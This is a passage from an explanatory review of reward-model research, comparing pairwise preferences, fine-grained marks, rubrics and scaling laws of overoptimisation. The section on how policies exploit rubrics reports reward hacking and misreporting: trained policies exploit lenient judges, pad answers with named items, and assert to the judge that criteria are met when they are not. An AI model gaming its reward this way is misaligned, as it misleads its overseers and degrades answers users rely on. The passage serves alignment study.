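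Separate reward models also let a developer adjust the balance between criteria. When Wu and colleagues cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, but answers became 46% longer and less relevant. When they removed the relevance model altogether, the policy copied large parts of the passages and its answers became 76% longer. Without the factual model, it answered questions directly and often invented the facts.

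A second task separately tested the value of giving feedback at specific locations in the text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward. One version received a single reward at the end of the text, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the versions differed mainly in when the model received them. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The researchers tuned the drift penalty separately for each version and chose different values, which may account for some of the gap.

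### Later tests with newer models

The closest follow-up with human labels, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four annotators read pairs of long answers based on a source document, marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. The difference is small, probably because reading and weighing two long answers takes most of the time in either case.

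The language model then rewrote the disliked passages one after another. A policy trained on 277 pairs, each containing an original answer and its final rewrite, was rated 1612 in human evaluations, compared with 1465 for a policy trained on 277 ordinary choices. That 147-point gap corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons. Using each rewriting step as a separate pair, 1,303 in all, raised the rating to 1634, but this increase could be due to chance.

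That is a large gain for 9% more time, but the marks changed the answer pairs as well as the labels. Comparing an answer with its own rewrite is close to a controlled comparison, while an ordinary choice is between two unrelated answers. The experiment did not include rewrites made without human marks, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from better pairs. Annotators also showed negligible agreement on exactly which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators were not asked to mark every fault, so two people could mark different passages and still accept each other's criticisms.

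Human marks can also train a model to find errors in new text. *HARPO* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B to do this, using passages in summaries and answers that people had marked as unsupported.

Showing where errors occur may matter less than judging factual accuracy separately from other criteria. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 if a language model found no contradiction between the whole answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Like a preference label, this reward carries at most one bit and does not show where errors are, but it covers only one criterion. They compared it with a finer score, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. With Qwen3-4B, the pass-or-fail reward cut the rate of false claims by 43%, and the finer score cut it by 29%. With Qwen3-8B, the finer score lowered performance on AlpacaEval,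 a test of general answer quality, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the pass-or-fail reward.

Chen and colleagues suggest that partial credit lets a policy raise its score by changing its style. The two rewards also check facts differently, one by looking for contradictions and the other by looking for support, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how fine-grained the reward is.

Unlike Wu and colleagues' completeness model, factual rewards of either kind don't measure whether an answer is complete. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model could score very highly on both factuality and detail and still be useless. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) notes that checks on individual claims miss what an answer leaves out, and adds a list of information that a good answer to each question should include.

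### When detailed labels made reward models worse

More detailed labels do not always help. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,000 AI-generated images, each with nine human ratings of how satisfying it was for its prompt. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted, bright or photorealistic and whether it matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score.

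The model trained only on overall ratings predicted new ratings better, even with the same number of images. Its advantage was larger at a fixed budget, because Collins and colleagues counted each attribute label as equal to an overall rating. That overstated the effort most attribute labels take. When annotators later compared images on eight of the attributes, most judgments took 13 to 24 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for an overall comparison. The exception was distortion, which took 56 seconds to judge.

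Automated systems, not people, supplied the attribute labels in this experiment. PaLI, a model that processes images and text, scored the image qualities, and a question-answering method checked each image against its prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence about what human marks would add. The reward model's design may also explain the result, because all its information about an image had to pass through the 12 attributes. For example, if no attribute covered composition, the detailed model couldn't learn that people liked an image for its composition, even from the overall ratings it also received.

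The disadvantage almost disappeared when people compared the images that each reward model rated highly. They preferred the overall-ratings model's choice in 25.6% of cases and the detailed model's choice in 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

A second experiment replaced human ratings with a known rule, which labelled an image good or bad based on PaLI's scores for whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned these three attributes now predicted the label better than one trained on the label alone. Adding the other attributes made little difference, while training only on attributes outside the rule made predictions much worse. Detailed labels can therefore help if developers know which attributes matter, but for real preferences they usually don't.

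### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, many developers have rewarded separate criteria without asking people to mark answers at all. A *rubric* is a checklist for a particular prompt, and a language model acting as judge decides whether an answer meets each item. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early paper on the method, reports gains on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that also uses rubrics, and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

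A rubric for the altitude question might have five items, each with a weight of 1: the answer concludes that boiled food cooks more slowly, mentions the lower boiling point, discusses pasta, discusses rice, and discusses eggs. Answer A meets the first two items and scores 40%. Answer B misses only the conclusion and scores 80%. Raising the conclusion's weight to 5 would reverse the order, with 67% for A and 44% for B, but someone has to know that the conclusion should count for more.

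The sum also discards information from the judge's verdicts. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. Five yes-or-no items have 32 possible patterns but, with equal weights, only six possible totals. An answer that discusses pasta and rice and gets everything else wrong would score 40%, the same as Answer A.

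Rubrics may reduce style bias. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) trained the same language model on preference pairs labelled either with rubrics or by Skywork, a conventional reward model. On Arena-Hard, adjusting for style lowered the win rate of the Skywork-trained policy by 4.8 points, to about 50%, and raised that of the rubric-trained policy by 2.8 points, to 57%. The learned rubrics explicitly favoured clarity and conciseness, which may explain the difference. Other comparisons are mixed. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), training on checklists gave better results on most benchmarks, but training on a Skywork model's scores gave much better results on AlpacaEval.

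The effect depends heavily on the rubric's quality. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. One based on Qwen3-8B was 61.0% accurate without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they distinguished the better answer from the worse one, so some of this difference comes from the sorting itself. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) found that rubric-based judgments generally become less accurate when the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

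C2 needs no detailed labels. It uses ordinary preference pairs to find which rubrics lead a model to the right choice, then trains one model to write such rubrics and another to ignore misleading ones. On the full RM-Bench benchmark, it reached 87.8% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for a reasoning reward model trained on the same kind of pairs. Some of the benefit of separate criteria is therefore available without changing the label format.

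Two results on length seem to conflict. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges with rubrics gave almost the same average score, 0.875 and 0.868, to two groups of answers, although the answers in one group were 2.3 times as long. But when *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked the same two models for longer answers, their scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters. A wordy writer can use more text to cover the same points, while a model asked for more detail will probably cover additional ones. The judge may be right to credit those points, even if the user didn't need them. Some benchmarks now penalize length. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), HealthBench Professional deducts about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000.

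### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can raise its rubric score by exploiting the judge's grading errors, or by meeting the listed criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on medical and science questions.

One test of careless judging had three stronger models check the criteria that a judge had newly credited during training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. With the better judge GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required claim, or only covered the right general topic.

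The better judge didn't prevent the other problem. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a likely reason. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The analysis is correlational, and all the evaluators were language models.

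*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using physician-written criteria that were kept out of training, although a language model applied them. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on detailed checklists from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required a referral that wasn't buried in text.

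The researchers then tested possible causes. Shortening the answers by 42% did not help, so length alone was not the problem. They also edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore make up for a missed decision by naming extra items, as answer B does with pasta, rice and eggs.

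Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered part of the loss. One version grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, which recovered about a third. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give a single score recovered nearly 40%. The proposed method, ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 35.0 on the checklists and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, where the untrained model scored much higher, at 54.1.

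Grouping criteria can also remove credit for a correct conclusion. If the conclusion and the three foods form one group in the altitude rubric, B's score falls from 80% to 20%, because its foods no longer count without the right conclusion. But A's score also falls to 20%, because it reaches the right conclusion without naming any foods.

The damage did not appear in every domain. Two language models judging without a rubric preferred the rubric-trained policies to the untrained model in writing and dialogue, but disagreed in science. *Health-SCORE* (2026) found that rubric training shortened medical answers from 683 tokens to 364, though it cautions that short answers can also exploit a rubric.

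Policies also learn to address the judge directly. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly asserted that its answer met the rubric even when the requested explanation was missing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies such behaviour under controlled conditions by planting known biases in a judge and recording when the policy starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out criteria during training so that the policy has no fixed list to exploit.

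### Preferences that stated criteria miss

One argument for overall judgments is that people recognise qualities they can't put into a checklist. The best evidence for this comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 317 million real-world judgments on 2.8 million texts in seven fields.

For each of 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes a story received, they compared two kinds of model. One saw only how a text scored on stated criteria, including both checks that a program can run and descriptions that a language model can apply. The other was trained on the full text as well. They measured each model by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one, where 0.5 is guesswork. The share of predictable preference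 that the criteria capture is then:

share = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

In predicting votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Chance would score 0.5, so the criteria achieved 57% of the full model's improvement over chance (0.165 / 0.292).

Across whole fields, criteria captured at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Results varied more between individual tasks, where criteria missed up to 28% in coding and 26% in mathematics. For academic papers, criteria captured 64% of what predicted prizes, 61% of what predicted acceptance and 58% of what predicted citations. Humour was easier to put into words than the researchers had expected, and criteria captured about 85% for votes on jokes.

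The researchers checked whether they had missed some criteria or described them badly. They used four methods to search for criteria, then estimated from the rate of new discoveries how much further searching could add. For the Reddit stories, the estimated limit was 0.668, barely above the 0.665 already reached. Better descriptions and stronger judges also added little. To keep the full model from using irrelevant features, such as the time of a post, they tested for these and removed or adjusted for them.

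The difference affected which texts the models chose. When people had picked one text from a group and the two models disagreed about it, the full model was right 1.4 times as often as the criteria-based model on accepted mathematics answers and 4.4 times as often on paper citations. Two annotators read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria-based model did. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but found these qualities hard to define further.

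The data consist of votes, decisions by editors and reviewers, and selections for prizes, whereas preference labels come from raters comparing answer pairs that a developer showed them. Spangher and colleagues suggest that people who know they are being observed tend to fall back on criteria they can state, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary preference data. They refer to "gaps" and don't claim to have proved that the missing part is tacit knowledge. They did not train a policy on either kind of model.

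Not everything that predicts a vote is a sign of quality. Citations partly reflect popularity, and programs that checked correctness did little better than chance at predicting which mathematics answers users accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. A model trained on overall verdicts could therefore learn a community's taste well and still rank a wrong answer first. The most important criterion for the altitude question is easy to state, and a checklist that gave it enough weight would rank answer A higher. But a checklist for Lambert's two goldfish poems could cover rhyme and length and still miss why most readers prefer one of them.

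## How much of reward-model failure comes from the label format

Suppose a reward model scores answer B, which draws a false conclusion about cooking at altitude, higher than answer A. The cause may be the pairwise label, which left out the rater's reason, but there are five other possible causes. The raters may have missed the error, or seen it and preferred the bullet points anyway. The developer may have collected too few pairs in which the longer answer was wrong. The language model that the reward model started from may already have favoured long, bulleted pages. Strong optimisation can also turn a tiny remaining error in the reward into a common fault in the policy.

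Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise. They thought that better practice could reduce careless mistakes, but that tasks too hard for people to judge would need something other than RLHF. They did not estimate how much each problem contributes.

Separating the causes of reward-model failure takes experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) changed what raters could look up, and *AIR* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) changed which answers were paired. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) changed the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) removed rater error and varied the optimisation pressure.

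| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters can't see the error | The same raters judge similar pairs with and without tools, time or expert help | Liu and colleagues: search tools and guidelines made labels more useful |
| Raters like the style | Raters compare versions of an answer that differ only in style | Bharadwaj and colleagues: people slightly disliked five features on average, while reward models favoured them |
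| The format discards the reason or strength | The same raters label the same pairs in two formats, and the same learner trains on each | *HelpSteer2-Preference*: small differences between formats |
| The sampled pairs tie features together | The same kinds of answers, paired differently | He and colleagues: large losses when an answer's source predicted the verdict |
| The learner has its own leanings | The same labels and training, with a different starting model | Christian and colleagues: lasting differences in values |
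| Optimisation exploits remaining errors | The same reward model under rising pressure, with the true reward known | Gao and colleagues: true reward rose, then fell |

### Overoptimisation with error-free labels

Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised against those models. The labels contained no errors by the gold model's standard and no rater bias towards style, but the gold score still rose at first and then fell, while the trained models' scores kept rising.

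For best-of-N selection, the true reward followed this curve:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of selected answers and the starting model's. It is about 2.4 when the reward model picks from 1,000 answers and 3.2 when it picks from 60,000. The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly errors in the reward model reduce it. Reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, so halving β doubles both the peak reward and the value of d where it occurs. The researchers chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

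Reward models improved without a change in label format. Larger models had a smaller β. More labels also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels gave substantially better results, while training four times on the same labels made no difference.

Random error alone can't explain why the true reward fell. Suppose a learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then always raises the true reward, and the real share of the apparent gain is:

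Var(truth) / ( Var(truth) + Var(noise) )

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, labels that carry little information would slow progress but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike those in the training pairs. For example, if longer answers were always better during training, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped being useful.

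The experiment doesn't rule out the label format as a cause of the fall, because every reward model in it learned from pairwise labels. Training the same models directly on the gold scores would have shown whether the format contributed. The researchers also point out that their setup excludes any gap between what people choose and what they want.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) confirmed that overoptimisation occurs with open models, using another model of human preferences as the truth. Its best-of-N experiments could not apply much optimisation pressure, so the researchers added 25% label noise to make the effect easier to observe. Wrong labels can therefore make overoptimisation worse, though it also occurs without them.

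*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The highest true reward these smaller models could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula still fitted well, though slightly less closely, when random choices reversed 33.6% of the labels.

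Aouad and colleagues explain this slow growth with a simple model, in which each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the starting model can't exceed:

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted divergence from the starting model, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

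The derivation also gives a rough upper bound on the gain from a better label format. The bound depends only on how many answers the raters saw, so it would be the same if they had given each answer an exact score. For a fixed p and large M and K, well-chosen comparisons come within a factor of √2 of that bound, so in this model exact scores could increase the gain by at most 41%. But the model treats answers as unrelated, which rules out errors such as favouring longer answers regardless of quality. Real reward models have to generalise from features that answers share, so labels that omit the reason for a preference could do more harm.

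### Better judgments in the same format

Liu and colleagues kept the pairwise labels and the Bradley–Terry loss and concentrated on the data. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. People checked a small part of the data under a strict protocol, and language models then labelled more pairs using similar human judgments as examples. For most of the data, the team used reward models to separate labels consistent with the earlier judgments from those that needed another check.

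The benefit was largest in the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The group's earlier reward model, trained on about 77,000 pairs, was 49.3% accurate there, and the new one was 86.5% accurate. Both were built on Llama 3.1 8B. Across all three parts of the benchmark, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 92.8%, or 80% fewer errors. Most of the old model's errors were therefore avoidable with pairwise labels.

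In tests with an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the initial reward model. Reversing the labels on pairs that curation had rejected and adding those pairs back did improve performance. Many of the original labels must have been wrong, since reversing purely random labels would not have helped.

Another test varied the help that human annotators received. It measured how much their labels improved an existing reward model, averaged over several benchmarks.

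| What annotators could use | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The above, with notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

This is good evidence that many errors come from annotators' working conditions. The same people produced pairwise labels under all three conditions. They labelled different but similar sets of pairs, which gave results up to 0.6 points apart before the test, so the first gain could be chance. Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine. Someone who looked up cooking times at altitude would probably have rejected answer B.

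However, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from annotators seeing differences between responses more clearly and how much came from better instructions. The notes specified criteria for each prompt, which may have made up for some of the vagueness of a holistic question. Annotators could also consult strong language models, so part of the gain may have come from information those models supplied. And since the experiment tested only one label format, it can't show whether error marks or scores from the same annotators, with the same help, would have improved the result even more.

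The choice of pairs can matter just as much. A study by He and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, with language models scoring the answers. Half the answers came from the policy's starting model and half from other models.

| Source of the winning and losing answers | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Either source could win | 29.4 |
| The starting model always won | 23.4 |
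| The other models always won | 15.9 |

The starting model scored 16.9 before any of this training, so the last set of pairs made it slightly worse. When one source always wins, a learner can match every label by recognising which source wrote the answer, without judging its quality. But the worst result may also depend on the learning method. He and colleagues note that direct preference optimisation makes a model's own answers less likely when they always lose, which can destabilise training. Training a separate reward model on the same pairs might have worked better.

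### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each scored single-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction tuning.

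The researchers then trained their own reward models from different starting models, using the same labels, loss and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. On a second dataset, about 100,000 pairs largely closed the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma. A marked gap also remained between two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That group deliberately preserved some of the starting model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

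These experiments isolate the learner's contribution, but they don't measure errors, since neither "love" nor "success" is a wrong answer. Ordinary preference datasets probably contain few pairs about such questions, and when the labels don't determine an answer, the reward model relies on what it learned earlier. Christian and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, so more of the original leaning may have remained than in full training. A different label format would help only if it gave the model information about the values involved.

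Liu and colleagues also report results on answers that do differ in quality. They trained reward models built on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 26 million pairs. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the Qwen-based model was 70.1% accurate and the Llama-based model was 86.5% accurate. The Llama-based model may have suited the training settings better, but the 16-point difference still shows how much can depend on the base model when the labels are the same.

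### The argument that comparisons are structurally flawed

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that better data can't solve the problem. A rater comparing two answers has to weigh accuracy, detail, tone and many other qualities, and the right balance depends on who is asking and why. A single choice can't express all this, so reward models learn surface features that often accompany a preferred answer, such as agreement with the user.

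Cheng argues that whether a statement is false doesn't depend on how much the user values a friendly tone, and that a person can check each error separately. Each prohibition also rules out some unacceptable answers, and adding another never brings them back, so with enough prohibitions, nearly every remaining answer should be acceptable. Cheng therefore recommends that developers ask raters what is wrong with an answer, and use preferences only for qualities such as creativity and tone, which are hard to define through prohibitions.

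The argument fits the altitude question well, since a rater who marks B's conclusion as false doesn't need to decide how many bullet points would make up for it. It also fits the findings of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose trained policies became less accurate under rubrics that put little weight on errors. But Cheng presents no new experiments, and the studies cited as support are not strong enough evidence for the argument. One found that penalising wrong mathematical solutions worked as well as standard reinforcement learning, but a program can check the final answer in mathematics, so the study didn't have to rely on human raters, who can miss errors. KTO, another method cited, learns from answers labelled as desirable as well as undesirable ones.

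Cheng also relies on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles. The method's reinforcement learning stage still trains a reward model on pairwise choices, which a language model makes by applying the principles. This changes the judge and the question it answers, but keeps the pairwise format.

Errors are also much harder to identify than the argument assumes. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual errors even when asked about them directly. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. A rater who believes that food cooks faster on a mountain will mark answer A as wrong when asked to identify errors.

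Sycophancy doesn't depend on pairwise labels either. Shapira and colleagues' theorem about optimisation applies to any reward, including one based on a list of prohibitions. On most prompts, the public reward models they tested gave higher scores to responses that corrected the user. A policy could also satisfy a long list of prohibitions by saying very little.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) give a mathematical version of the structural argument that avoids these objections by assuming that raters never make mistakes. They describe a language model as having a set of strategies learned in pretraining. Further training teaches it which strategy to use for which prompts, but it can't recognise the best one for every prompt. It therefore has to use some strategies on whole groups of prompts, even though they work better on some prompts in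 the group than on others.

Comparisons show which strategy wins on each prompt but not by how much, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the dangerous medical error. Zhao and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, every learning method does badly for some set of true values. The best possible policy then outperforms the learned one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of strategies. Adding a small number of exact scores, proportional to (log m)², is enough to keep this factor below a constant.

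This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real training fails this way. It also assumes that raters' choices contain no information about the strength of their preferences. If raters err at the rates given by the standard Bradley–Terry formula, their choices reveal preference strength, and earlier work shows that learning can succeed. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real errors are so informative, and they prove that learning can still fail under a variant of the formula.

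They also tested how preferences affect backtracking, in which a model reconsiders an earlier step. Backtracking makes solutions to easy problems longer but can help a model solve hard ones. For each of 50 questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. Because both answers were always correct, the test excluded cases where only backtracking led to the right answer. Including those cases would give raters a reason to prefer backtracking, so the preference for direct answers may be due as much to the choice of pairs as to the label format.

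### Experiments that change the format

Liu and colleagues made large gains with pairwise labels, which gives some support to the view that the data and the learner are to blame for reward-model failure. But those gains don't rule out further gains from another label format. To test this directly, researchers would have to give the same learner the same pairs in two formats.

Whitfill and Slocum's simulation comes closest to answering this question. They used a reward model to supply the true scores for pairs from a public dataset, and labelled each pair either with the winner or with the exact difference in score. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the differences had a higher true reward after 2,000 steps than one trained on the winners had after more than 14,000. The two did about equally well on pairs with a small difference in score, and the advantage of training on exact differences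 grew as that difference increased.

That is strong evidence that choices can discard useful information, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the two versions also used different losses and the choices contained no random errors from which a learner could have inferred how strong each preference was. Human raters also can't supply exact differences, and training on their stated payment amounts brought much smaller gains.

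He and colleagues varied the question they asked a language model rater. Policies averaged 43.5 across five benchmarks when the rater scored each answer separately, and 41.5 when it compared two answers. Adding detailed guidelines and explanations to the comparison lowered the average to 40.3. The starting model scored 34.0, so every version helped, and the simplest question helped most. Because the researchers converted all the judgments into pairs before training, the test shows that the question affects the rater's judgment, but not what a model could learn from the scores or explanations themselves.

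### How large the format's share could be

On tests that ask a reward model to pick the better of two whole answers, the measured effect of label format ranges from nothing to about a third of the errors. *HelpSteer2-Preference* replaced plain choices with helpfulness scores and reduced the error rate on RewardBench from 8.5% to 7.0%, or by about 18%. Afsharrad and colleagues used graded preferences and reduced the number of errors by 35%. Training on written reasons increased errors, and using payment amounts barely changed overall accuracy. These figures come from particular datasets and learners, and pairwise tests barely measure how well a model identifies the errors that matter most.

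The label format plausibly matters most when an answer is long and mostly good but contains a specific error that raters can see. Marking the false sentence then provides information that would otherwise take many comparisons of whole answers to obtain. The measured gains are smaller than this reasoning suggests. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained on marked errors wrote 16% fewer sentences with factual errors than the one trained on overall preferences. Their models were small and their error detectors imperfect, so larger gains may be possible. Strength labels could matter a great deal when training has to weigh a serious error on one prompt against better wording on many others.

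When short answers differ in only one important respect, the choice usually shows the reason for it, so a more detailed label adds little. The format also matters little when raters share a false belief, because they will express it in scores, marks and written reasons too. If the longer answer is better in every sampled pair, overall quality scores will correlate with length, just as choices do. Separate marks for specific qualities could help in that case, but only if raters are asked about length.

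Dividing reward-model failure among causes so that the shares add up to 100% would be misleading, because different repairs can remove the same errors. Suppose a reward model makes 100 errors. Giving raters better tools would remove 60 of them, and having raters mark specific mistakes in responses would remove 50, but doing both would remove only 70. The label format appears responsible for 50 errors if the developer changes it first, but for only 10 if the developer provides the tools first.

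The closest thing to a published breakdown has the same problem. He et al. improved a preference dataset in stages and gained 1.8 points by changing how the rater judged answers, 2.5 by changing the choice of answer pairs and 1.1 by changing the choice of prompts. The judging method therefore accounted for about a third of the total gain and the choice of pairs for nearly half. But a different order of stages could have changed those shares, the raters were language models, and the gains don't show how much failure remained.

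A general estimate would require an experiment that varies all six causes together and checks the trained policies against known answers, which no study has yet done. Even with only two settings for each cause, the experiment would need 64 combinations, and the result would still depend on the tasks, the raters and the strength of each change.
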